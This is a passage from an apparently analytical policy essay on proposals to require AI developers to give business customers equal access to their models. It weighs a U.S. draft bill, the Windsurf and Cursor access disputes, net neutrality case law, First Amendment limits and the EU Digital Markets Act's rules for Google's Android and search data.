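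- favor affiliated companies when computing power is scarce,
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once, or
- use private business information from an outside application to compete with it.

It also could not make access to its products depend on any of these practices.

The third clause would require developers to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and on service quality. A dispute in June 2026 showed why publishing quality policies could matter. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 switched to a less capable model when an AI researcher used it to build AI, and that Anthropic only agreed to make this limit visible after researchers complained. The clause would have required Anthropic to publish such a policy. However, publishing prices might make discounts rarer, because each of the few large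 sellers could immediately see when another offered one.

Finally, the draft exempts developers from serving companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or are on federal sanctions and security lists, and it allows them to comply with court orders and other laws. Another exception covers fraud, illegal activity and security incidents, but it contains a drafting mistake that Congress could fix in a few words. Read literally, it means that the law does not *require* a developer to protect against fraud, whereas Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that the law does not *prevent* it from doing so.

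The definitions need more work. The draft defines a "foundation model" as any AI component that uses computational or statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which would include a spam filter. It sets no minimum size or market share, so a three-person start-up would have to publish its prices just as OpenAI would. It also does not settle who would enforce the rules, but suggests the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission or a future digital regulator, perhaps alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits.

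### Applying the draft to Windsurf

Ramzanali and Rajan write that Anthropic could not have curtailed Windsurf's access under their rule. They are probably right, but it depends on what "similarly situated" means. Windsurf and Cursor sold the same kind of product to the same kind of user and bought the same models. The relevant difference was that OpenAI seemed about to buy Windsurf. If a regulator accepted a customer's future owner as a legitimate difference, the rule would fail in the case that inspired it. The draft lists the developer's own affiliations as irrelevant but does not mention a customer's ties to the developer's competitor, and adding a sentence about those ties would settle the matter.

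A capacity shortage would probably not have excused Anthropic. If it had been 10% short of the computing power its customers wanted, it could have cut every customer's allowance by 10% or sold guaranteed capacity at a higher price to anyone who wanted it. But it could not have used Windsurf's potential buyer as a reason to serve Windsurf hardly at all while serving Cursor in full. The ban on favoring affiliates would also have stopped it from protecting Claude Code's capacity while outside tools went short.

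That last restriction is burdensome because shortages are common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen closer to eightyfold. A developer in that position might have to slow down its own product to keep competitors supplied. A regulator would need internal capacity data to tell a real shortage from an excuse, and the draft does not specify which side would bear the burden of proof.

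Ramzanali and Rajan explicitly allow tiers of service at different prices as long as they do not discriminate unreasonably, so Anthropic could still charge more for faster answers. Its flat-rate subscriptions are a harder case. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools, such as the open-source OpenCode, which had posed as Claude Code to run on consumer plans costing up to $200 a month. One user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

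Anthropic explained that the outside tools caused bugs it could not diagnose. Whatever Anthropic's motive, users of its own tool, Claude Code, got a price that OpenCode's users no longer could. Anthropic might defend the difference by showing that Claude Code limits how fast subscribers use the model and therefore costs less to supply. The outcome of the dispute would depend on usage records. This case is in some ways a better test of the draft than Windsurf, because it concerns a lasting advantage for the developer's own product.

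### OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor

In another case, in August 2026, OpenAI moved to end Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock, and Shah and Kalia of Reuters reported that SpaceX completed the purchase in August. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated August 28, OpenAI announced that it would withhold future models from Cursor and proposed to end existing service on November 12. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

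OpenAI said it acted out of distrust. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the social network, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to tbreak, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell responded that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure."

Under the Vanderbilt draft, OpenAI would have a better defense than Anthropic had in 2025. An owner's record of broken contracts is a more relevant difference than the fact that it competes. OpenAI also gave almost eleven weeks' notice. But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything, and Cursor had been its customer for nearly four years. OpenAI also sells its own coding agent, Codex, which stands to gain from the withdrawal. A regulator might reasonably ask why audits or tighter contract terms would not have been enough.

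Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI. Anthropic had been renting computing capacity from SpaceX since the spring, which IDC (2026), a market research firm, considers a plausible reason why it supported Cursor after cutting off Windsurf. If IDC is right, a coding company's access to Claude depended partly on what its new owner could offer Anthropic. The draft's clause on partners seems to cover this kind of favoritism, but "partnership or other affiliation" is vague enough that a court would have to decide whether renting a data center counts.

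### Arguments against a neutrality rule

Kaplan's remark reflects the common view that a business should be free to refuse to supply a competitor, and American antitrust law mostly allows this. Ramzanali and Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, answer that Congress has overridden this freedom before, for railroads and then for telegraph and telephone companies. Whether it should do so again depends on how much customers need the supplier. A farmer served by a single railroad had fewer options than a software company that can choose among several models.

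Developers also worry that competitors will train models on their models' outputs, as Stanford researchers did when they trained Alpaca on the output of an OpenAI model. None of the draft's exceptions clearly covers a paying customer who does this openly. A developer could respond neutrally by forbidding every customer to train a competing model on its outputs and cutting off those who break the rule. That would restrict a use of the model instead of a class of customer. Anthropic's terms are much broader. They ban building any competing product, and read literally, they could cover every coding agent that competes with Claude Code. A company that enforces such a term against only some customers has the power that a neutrality rule is supposed to remove.

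The effect on investment is harder to judge. If outside companies get each new model on the same day and on the same terms as the developer's own application, the developer earns less from combining its model and application. It may also have to delay features it designed together with the model. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the gains will come from thousands of start-ups that can build without fear of losing their supplier. Neither side offers an estimate. The draft lets developers set a high price for everyone, which protects much of the reward for training a good model.

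But that freedom also weakens the protection for start-ups. For example, Anthropic might charge $10 through its API for a task that costs it $2 to run, and sell the same task through Claude Code for $9. An outside tool that matched the $9 price would lose $1 on each task. Claude Code would show the same loss if Anthropic's accounts charged it the same $10, but the company as a whole would make $7. The outside tool would go out of business even though both tools faced equal terms. To prevent this, a neutrality rule would need some control over the gap between the API price and the Claude Code price.

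The best argument against the proposal is probably that other models are available. Competing developers offered substitutes to Windsurf, OpenCode and Cursor almost at once. Windsurf moved users toward Gemini and survived. When Anthropic blocked OpenCode, its creator announced that he was working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode. Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, and Anthropic was eager to supply more.

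Ramzanali and Rajan anticipate this argument with the idea of a "serial monopoly," in which one developer after another leads the market for a few months and exploits its lead. They suggest that this could harm application companies more than an ordinary monopoly, because small head starts grow quickly when technology changes fast. They do not measure the effect, and a lead of a few months would usually end before a regulator could complete a hearing. The idea better supports a narrower rule, such as a minimum notice period. Windsurf's immediate problem was that it had only days to replace its most important supplier. Sixty or ninety days' notice would have solved much of that problem while leaving Anthropic free to choose its customers in the longer run.

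### The platform-law alternative in Congress

Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress to the alternatives they consider. An FTC rule would face lawsuits over the agency's authority, antitrust cases would bind one developer at a time, and companies have little reason to adopt neutrality voluntarily. Ramzanali and Wheeler repeated the call for legislation in May 2026 and said state legislatures could also act. They noted that the European Commission had recently declined to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI.

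The bills that members of Congress have introduced since January 2026 take other approaches. In March, three House members proposed disclosure rules for how developers train and test foundation models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). Those rules would tell the public more about a model but would not give a company in Windsurf's position the right to use it.

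The American Innovation and Choice Online Act comes closer. Its 2022 version would have had the FTC and the Justice Department designate the platforms it covered, much as the European Commission designates gatekeepers. Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced it in June 2026 without that step. Under the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, a court would decide whether a company's platform qualifies once the FTC, the Justice Department or a state attorney general sues the company. A platform qualifies if its controlling company averages at least $175 billion in annual revenue and the platform reaches either 34% of Americans over the age of 12 or 34% of households as paying subscribers.

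Google easily passes the revenue test. Anthropic and OpenAI are far below it, so Anthropic could have cut off Windsurf even if the bill had been law. The bill might still cover OpenAI indirectly, because it treats anyone with 25% of a company's stock as controlling that company. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, although later share sales may have reduced that. It is also unclear whether an API is an "online platform" under the bill. Chatbots fit the definition fairly well, since it includes digital assistants and services that answer queries, but with an API, a developer's software sends requests to the model and the end user never visits the platform.

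For the companies it does cover, the bill goes further than the Vanderbilt draft in some respects. It bans them from enforcing terms of service in ways that discriminate among similarly situated business users, but only where that would materially harm competition. A company that claims a safety or security reason must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, with records from the time of the decision. Fines run from 1% to 10% of the company's American revenue for the period of the violation. A court could also order access restored for up to 120 days while a case continues, which would have been especially useful to Windsurf, whose dispute lasted about six weeks.

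The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice* lists supporters of the bill, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and Replit, which makes a coding agent. It also states that the bill gives officials no power to dictate AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter in Opposition to AICOA S.4746* (2026) warns that the bill would discourage useful product integration and slow AI innovation, and objects that it requires no proof of market power or harm to competition. The objection about harm is only partly right, because plaintiffs must prove harm to competition under the clauses on favoritism and terms of service. Under most other clauses, the company can escape liability by proving that there was none.

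Moss (2026), in *The Unpopular Reintroduction of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, argues that the bill is sector regulation that Congress would hand to judges because it lacks the votes to create a regulator. Courts, in her view, lack the technical expertise and rulemaking power for the job. She seems to have a point, since settling the disputes over Anthropic's capacity and Claude Code's pricing would require continuing access to a company's data. She is less convincing when she says that existing antitrust law already works well for digital markets. She cites the government's search case against Google, which began in 2020 and was still in the courts in 2026, to show that the bill's one-year deadline for trials is unrealistic, but a start-up that loses its main supplier cannot wait that long.

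## Net neutrality in the American courts

Ramzanali and Rajan suggested the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as one possible enforcer of AI neutrality. Since the late 2000s, the FCC has tried to enforce a similar rule, net neutrality, which forbids broadband companies such as Comcast from blocking lawful websites, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Congress did not change the relevant definitions during those ten years.

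### Telecommunications and information services

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 sorts communications businesses by what they do with a customer's information. A "telecommunications service" sends the information a customer chooses to the destination the customer chooses, "without change in the form or content." A company that sells this service to the public is a common carrier, with the usual duties on rates, interconnection and universal service. Those duties don't apply to the provider of an "information service," which offers the capability to generate, store, transform, retrieve or otherwise handle information over a telecommunications link.

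A telephone call is clearly telecommunications, and Netflix is clearly an information service. Broadband is harder to classify, because subscribers buy a connection but use it mostly to reach material on other companies' computers. For almost 20 years the FCC classified internet access as an information service. It tried to impose neutrality rules anyway in 2010, but the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held in 2014 that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers.

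In 2015 the FCC, under Tom Wheeler, reclassified broadband as telecommunications. The first Trump administration's FCC reversed this in December 2017, and the Biden administration's FCC restored the 2015 classification in April 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 and 2017 orders, although they contradicted each other, because a doctrine called Chevron deference required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in June 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best.

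The 2024 order used only a small part of utility law. The FCC declined to regulate broadband prices or make companies file their rates, and the government said the order set aside "the bulk" of the common-carrier requirements. That left mainly a neutrality rule, much like the Vanderbilt draft.

In the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), three judges set aside the FCC's net neutrality order. Relying on the phrase "offering of a capability," they held that a company offers an information service if it gives customers the capability to retrieve information, even if it doesn't process the information itself. Broadband met this test, they reasoned, because subscribers can retrieve films from Netflix's servers. The FCC objected that telephone companies would then offer information services too, since callers get information from whoever answers. The judges replied that a telephone call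 transmits speech that people create as they talk, whereas a website's visitor interacts with data stored on a computer.

That reply is not entirely satisfying, because people also make live calls over broadband, but the ruling stands. According to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185*, the full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and in August the public interest groups that supported the rules decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review it.

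### Why an AI model is not a telephone line

An AI model is much easier to classify than broadband. A customer who sends Claude a contract and asks for a summary wants the content changed, and "generating" is the first activity in the statute's definition of an information service. The FCC's 2024 order counted "machine learning capabilities" among the features that make websites information services, and the Sixth Circuit noted that everyone agreed with the FCC about websites. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have stayed outside the common-carrier rules even if the FCC had won. The passage on machine learning also mentions cloud computing, so the FCC could not easily use the 1996 law to impose Sitaraman's proposed cloud rules either.

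API customers buy transmission from a broadband company and pay the developer for processing, which weakens any future FCC argument that an API is a transmission service separate from the model behind it. The FCC also could not accept the "information service" label and impose neutrality anyway, because of the 2014 decision. The Sixth Circuit panel that suspended the FCC's order in August 2024 also thought that the status of broadband was probably a "major question," on which an agency needs clear permission from Congress. The final opinion did not decide that issue, but an attempt to regulate AI under a telephone law would almost certainly raise it.

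A federal neutrality rule for AI therefore needs a new statute. The Vanderbilt draft avoids the categories in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 by applying directly to foundation models, so its scope depends more on its own loose definition of that term. Before Loper Bright in 2024, an agency could have clarified such a definition and expected courts to defer. Now Congress would have to write the definition carefully or expressly authorize an agency to define the term, which Loper Bright still allows.

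### The FCC's assignment on state AI laws

The FCC has taken up AI for a different purpose, to limit state regulation. In September 2025 the FCC (2025) opened an inquiry into state and local obstacles to building wired networks. In one paragraph, it asked whether state AI laws were effectively prohibiting telecommunications service, which the 1996 Act forbids states to do. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reported that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a trade association, supported the inquiry.

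Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia objected in *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), calling AI "a classic information service" and citing a 2019 decision in which the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC cannot override state law in an area it has no authority to regulate. The objection is strong, and awkward for FCC chairman Brendan Carr, who voted against the 2024 net neutrality order. A broad reading of "information service" frees companies from the FCC's common-carrier rules, but it also weakens the FCC's power to free them from state rules.

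In section 6 of an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (White House, 2025). The chairman must do so within 90 days after the Commerce Department identifies the state laws it objects to. Those laws must include any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" (Federal Register, 2025).

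The next day, Carr announced that the FCC would open the proceeding (Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025). Five days later he told senators that he would be "open-minded" about the assignment (FedScoop, *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order*, 2025). But the Commerce Department missed its own deadline in March and, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), had still not published its list in late April, so the FCC's 90 days had not begun.

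At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. It did not mention an FCC standard. Even if the FCC adopts a disclosure standard, it would not give API customers a right of access or protection on price.

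### Platforms as common carriers

A new statute would solve the problem of the FCC's authority but not the First Amendment problem. The government generally cannot tell a newspaper what to print, but it has long required telephone companies to carry everyone's calls. Regulation of AI developers has to fit somewhere between these two examples.

Justice Thomas's 2021 opinion came in a case about whether President Trump could block critics from his Twitter account. The Supreme Court ended the case because Trump had left office. Thomas agreed with that outcome but wrote separately that some digital platforms might be similar enough to common carriers, or to places open to the public such as inns, for legislatures to require them to serve everyone. He compared platforms to telephone networks, which carry messages between users and become more valuable as more people join. He did not reach a firm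 conclusion, and no other justice joined his opinion.

In 2021, Florida limited large social media platforms' ability to ban political candidates and required them to apply their moderation standards consistently. Texas passed a law the same year that barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and its legislature declared such platforms common carriers. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, while another upheld the Texas law.

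In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court threw out both decisions. All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws might cover, as they must before ruling on a law as a whole. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan added that when Facebook or YouTube selects and ranks posts for its main feed, it makes editorial choices that the First Amendment protects, and Texas may not override them to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

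The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to services such as private messaging, and to feeds based only on a user's behavior and not on the company's own standards. It also did not address the common-carrier argument, an omission that Justice Samuel Alito criticized. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, was unsure whether a person has made a protected choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to identify them.

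Ohio tried to reach a similar result without passing a law. In 2021 its attorney general asked a state court to declare Google's search engine a common carrier, with a duty not to favor Google's own products in the results. A judge let the claim go forward in 2022, but the court eventually ruled for Google. Search is hard to describe as carriage, because a search engine has to rank some pages above others to be useful.

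### Editing answers and selling access

Shaping a model's answers is closer to editing than to carrying other people's messages. David Lawrence, policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, draws this contrast in a 2024 Network Law Review essay, *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* He writes that telephone networks are passive pipes, whereas a model produces the content itself. Developers also write general rules for how their models should behave, including in political disputes. A law requiring every chatbot to treat opposing views equally would replace those rules with the state's, much as Texas tried to do with social media feeds.

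A chatbot's answers are arguably not its developer's own speech, since no OpenAI employee reads an answer before the user does, and the same model will argue for a tax cut or against it on request. Judges in injury cases about chatbots have not settled whether the output is speech at all. However, people at the company wrote the general rules, which express views about what is harmful or fair, and a law about viewpoints would target those rules.

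A neutrality rule for API customers raises a smaller problem because it does not need to affect a model's answers. Anthropic could still decide what Claude refuses to do and how it discusses abortion. It would only have to offer the same Claude to Cursor and Windsurf on the same terms.

The Supreme Court's 1945 ruling against the Associated Press is a useful precedent. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member papers, let members keep local competitors from joining. The Court held that this violated antitrust law and rejected the agency's First Amendment defense. The agency had to stop discriminating against its members' competitors, but it kept full control of its reporting. The precedent is imperfect because the agency had broken the law, while a neutrality statute would apply to developers that had not.

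The D.C. Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to the 2015 net neutrality rules because broadband companies carried traffic without selecting it. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented when it declined to rehear the case in 2017. He argued that the government could not limit a broadband company's editorial choices without first showing that the company had market power. If the Supreme Court took that view and treated API sales as speech, the evidence about competition among AI developers would affect whether regulating them this way was constitutional. A rule that covered three-person start-ups, as the Vanderbilt draft does, would be especially hard to defend.

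A duty to serve every customer can also conflict with the First Amendment because of the customer's own message. Suppose a developer refuses to supply a lawful application that writes racist jokes. In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples when she objected to the message. Composing jokes for a customer is more like designing a website than carrying a telephone call. A statute could avoid most such disputes, and protect refusals on safety grounds, by letting developers ban any use as long as the ban applies to every customer.

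AI developers that claim free-speech rights as editors may also have to accept liability for what their models say. In August 2024 a federal appeals court relied on Moody to conclude that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company from a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl. A developer that calls its model's answers protected speech will find it harder to argue that they are someone else's content, which is what Section 230 covers.

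### California's net neutrality law

After the FCC repealed its rules in 2017, California passed a similar state law in 2018. It bans blocking, slowing and paid priority, along with some deals that exempt favored applications from data limits. The Justice Department sued but later dropped its case. Broadband companies continued their own suit until they lost an appeal in 2022. The appeals court reasoned that the FCC gave up its authority to impose such rules when it classified broadband as an information service, and so could not stop California from imposing them. State laws also survived the 2025 ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

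The same reasoning would help a state that wanted an AI neutrality law, since the FCC has even less authority over models than over broadband. New York even regulates price, requiring broadband companies to offer low-income households a plan for about $15 a month. A federal appeals court upheld that law in 2024. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reported that a cable group was still arguing in September 2026 that the FCC could stop states from regulating broadband rates.

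Congress could override state AI neutrality laws, but the leading House bill would probably leave them in place. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A ban on favoring Claude Code over Cursor seems to fall outside all three. A state law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, and developers would probably argue that it burdened interstate commerce. That argument has some practical basis, because a developer might find it easier to change its terms nationwide than to run a separate API for Californians.

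### The telephone monopoly and its lessons

Lawrence also uses telephone history to argue that a company can block innovation in a neighboring market. Before its breakup, the Bell System controlled more than 85% of local telephone service and 82% of the equipment market. It barred customers from attaching other companies' devices to its lines. The FCC rejected that ban in its 1968 Carterfone decision, and standard telephone jacks later made it easy to connect any manufacturer's equipment. The number of equipment companies nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and inventions such as the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem followed.

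The breakup had a similar effect. In 1982, when AT&T agreed to give up Bell's local companies, they bought 92% of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer. Four years later, they bought 58% from it. Lawrence suggests that AI developers could use restrictive licenses as Bell used its ban on attachments. Anthropic's ban on building competing products is a plausible example. But the equipment makers that Bell shut out had almost no other network to sell to, whereas Windsurf could turn to Google. The FCC also had a legal basis for Carterfone that it lacks for AI, because Bell was already a common carrier.

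Lawrence does not think expensive networks always lead to monopoly. The United States has three large national mobile networks despite the cost of building them, and he credits competition between operators, more than mandatory sharing, for regular upgrades. He thinks the AI market could also support several model developers.

About a decade before ChatGPT, Adam Thierer's *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* argued against regulating social networks as utilities. Thierer especially objected to "API neutrality," an earlier proposal to require platforms to open their APIs to outside developers on equal terms. He argued that utility regulation had usually harmed innovation and competition, and that treating a young company as an essential facility could help make it one. He preferred transparency and data portability, and thought the First Amendment protected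 a platform's editorial discretion.

The majority opinion in Moody later supported Thierer on that last point, at least for feeds. His economic argument has a more mixed record. In November 2025 a federal judge found that Facebook's owner, Meta, was not a monopolist, partly because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. But Facebook and Twitter had both cut off outside applications that depended on their APIs, which API neutrality would have restricted. Thierer's warning about creating monopolies also applies more to exclusive licenses than to neutrality rules.

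Wheeler draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same period. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), he argues that companies like Google and Facebook grew because the internet was open, then closed their own systems to newcomers. He thinks AI developers could do the same through their APIs. He writes that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how customers connected to GPT-3.5. A neutrality rule would not have prevented this, since OpenAI could have made the same change for everyone. As with Windsurf, a minimum notice period would have helped more.

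In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler credits the 1996 Act with regulating how powerful companies behaved at bottlenecks instead of predicting where technology would go. He wants an expert agency to guarantee fair access to computing power and models first, then turn to audits and safety evaluation, because regulators cannot audit systems they cannot see or test.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a less encouraging model than Wheeler suggests. He concedes that scale won out over competition and that much of the old AT&T has reassembled. Congress did make one prediction about technology in the Act, that telecommunications and information services would remain separate businesses, and that distinction eventually defeated the net neutrality policy he had introduced as FCC chairman. His order of priorities is also doubtful for safety, because a legislature could require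 a developer to submit a model for government testing before release without first guaranteeing any business the right to buy it.

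## The European Union's decision not to list generative AI in the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act, already has some of the powers that Wheeler wants for an American agency. The Act's main duties took effect in March 2024. On April 28, 2026, the Commission published its first review of the Act and decided not to propose any amendment, although many of the companies and groups it consulted wanted generative AI added to the list of services the Act covers. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore still have no duties under the Act. Google has many duties because it owns Android and the leading search engine, and the Commission has begun to use those duties to help other chatbots compete with Gemini.

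### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Act lists ten kinds of core platform service: online intermediation (which includes app stores and marketplaces), search engines, social networks, video-sharing sites, messaging services, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. It does not list AI models, or chatbots as such.

Most gatekeepers qualify by size. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published with the review, sets out the thresholds. The company must have had a turnover in the Union of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union in each of those three years. OpenAI and Anthropic easily exceed the market-value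 threshold.

A service that meets these thresholds is only presumed to be an important gateway. Companies have tried to rebut that presumption 15 times, and the Commission accepted seven of those arguments outright. It did not designate Gmail, for example, partly because email runs on open standards. The Commission can also investigate and designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPad operating system. In April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers, with 23 designated services between them.

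A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's, require customers of one core service to sign up for another, or combine personal data from a core service with data from elsewhere unless the user agrees. It also may not use its business customers' private data to compete with them. It must let users change default settings and take their data to another service. The owner of an operating system must give other companies free access to the system's features, and app stores, search engines and social networks must offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

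Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*), and 20% for repeated violations. The Commission has stayed well below the maximum. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

### What the review decided

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) left the Act alone mainly for reasons that had little to do with AI. Gatekeepers had been under the full set of duties for only two years, and the Commission thought it could handle new problems through guidance, binding decisions and further designations. Commission staff wrote that AI was still maturing but might become "the most powerful general-purpose technology yet." They also saw economies of scale, network effects and vertical integration at several layers of the AI industry, the features that had justified the Act.

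The Commission postponed the question of whether to list generative AI, without finding that AI markets were competitive enough to leave alone. It could still designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category already on the list, or open a market investigation into whether AI needs its own category. Adding a category would require the European Parliament and the member states' governments to change the law.

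The first option is quicker and increasingly important. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls a device. A chatbot that writes a poem does not clearly fit that definition, but one that books a taxi does, so chatbots move closer to it as developers turn them into agents that act for the user. By April, no company had told the Commission that its assistant met the size thresholds.

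The three-year requirement is a large part of why OpenAI has not been designated. *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the Union by OpenAI's own count, more than three times the threshold. But OpenAI launched that function only in October 2024, so if the Commission treated it as a search engine under the Digital Markets Act, the presumption probably could not apply before 2028. Some of those consulted asked for a shorter period because AI services grow so fast. The Commission kept the three years, pointing out that it can designate a company below the thresholds. It can also impose lighter duties on a company that does not yet have a lasting position but foreseeably will. That power seems to suit OpenAI well, but the Commission had never used it.

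Adding generative AI to the Act's list would have done little for a company in Windsurf's position. The duty to offer fair terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so adding a category would not extend it to AI models. The Act would have barred Anthropic from using its customers' private data to compete with them, but Anthropic could still have stopped selling to Windsurf. A right to keep buying a model would require a new duty as well as a new category.

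### Google's duties for Gemini

Gemini is not a designated service either, but the Act applies where it interacts with one. The European Commission has been discussing with gatekeepers how the ban on combining personal data applies when they train AI models, so Google may need a user's consent before it trains Gemini on that person's YouTube history. The Commission is also monitoring AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results, because publishers complain of lost traffic. It is unsettled whether a summary counts as ranking Google's own service above a publisher's, and business users in publishing asked for an amendment stating that it does. Microsoft has similar duties for Windows, and has let users reassign the keyboard key that opens its Copilot assistant.

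Google's sales of Gemini through its API have no such connection to a designated service, so Google could charge one coding company more than another, or refuse to supply one of them, without breaking the Act.

The most detailed rules so far concern Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. On July 16, 2026, after a proceeding that began in January, the Commission adopted a binding decision on 11 Android features that AI services need. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Gemini has had almost exclusive use of many of these features. Gemini can wake when the user speaks, even with the screen off. It can read what is on the screen and suggest a reply, or open a supermarket's app in a hidden window and order groceries while the user does something else.

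Google must give other assistants the same abilities free of charge, and those abilities must work as well as they do for Gemini. It cannot reserve them for the assistant the user has set as the default. When Google adds a function to any of the 11 features, other companies must get it at the same time as Gemini. Ramzanali and Rajan want the same rule for new models. Google has until August 1, 2027, to make most of the changes, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

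Because an assistant that can operate someone's phone can also do a lot of damage, Google may restrict the five most sensitive features to companies that meet objective privacy and security standards. It may not add commercial conditions. Google and independent certifiers will assess applicants, and each applicant must get an answer within four weeks. These rules address safety more carefully than the Vanderbilt draft's loosely worded exception. Still, four weeks is not long to establish whether an AI agent can resist malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and Google will be helping to judge its own competitors.

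One of the 11 features is a foundation model. Google installs small versions of Gemini, called Gemini Nano, on Android phones, where they summarize or correct text without an internet connection. Other companies' AI services must be able to use these models on equal terms with Google's own, at no charge. This neutrality rule is probably the closest that European law has come to treating a model as a utility. But it applies only because Google made Gemini Nano part of the operating system and had already opened it to outside developers. The rule does not cover the much more capable models in Google's data centers.

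### Search data and Google's appeal

A second decision of the same day covers Google's obligation to give competing search engines data on what people type into Google Search and which results they click. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) states that chatbots with a search function also qualify to receive this data. Google must first remove identifying details, and may assess whether a recipient poses a serious security or privacy risk. The decision also contains a formula for the data's price. Sharing must begin in January 2027.

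Google has appealed both decisions. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, objected that they would expose private searches without sufficient anonymization and weaken Android's security (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also argues that Android is already open (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). An appeal to the Union's courts does not suspend a decision unless a judge orders it, so Google has to keep preparing to comply.

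The privacy objection deserves more weight than the claim about openness, which is hard to reconcile with the list of features that only Gemini could use. Search histories are hard to anonymize. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of some 650,000 customers with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one of them from her searches. The Commission says that privacy experts helped design its method. It can revise the method later, but that would not help anyone whose searches had already leaked.

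Commissioner Teresa Ribera said the decisions would help "smaller competitors," but some of the beneficiaries are large. ChatGPT will probably qualify for both the Android features and the search data, so OpenAI, one of the world's most valuable private companies, may benefit from a law written to restrain companies of its size. The help may be justified, because OpenAI is small compared with Google in search and cannot put ChatGPT on every Android phone. For now, the Digital Markets Act mostly treats frontier developers without their own operating systems as customers who need protection.

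### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

OpenAI was also among the companies that offered a chatbot through WhatsApp. Meta, which owns WhatsApp and has its own assistant there, then adopted a policy against other AI providers doing so. WhatsApp is a designated core platform service, but the Act's interoperability duty for messaging covers other messaging services, not chatbots.

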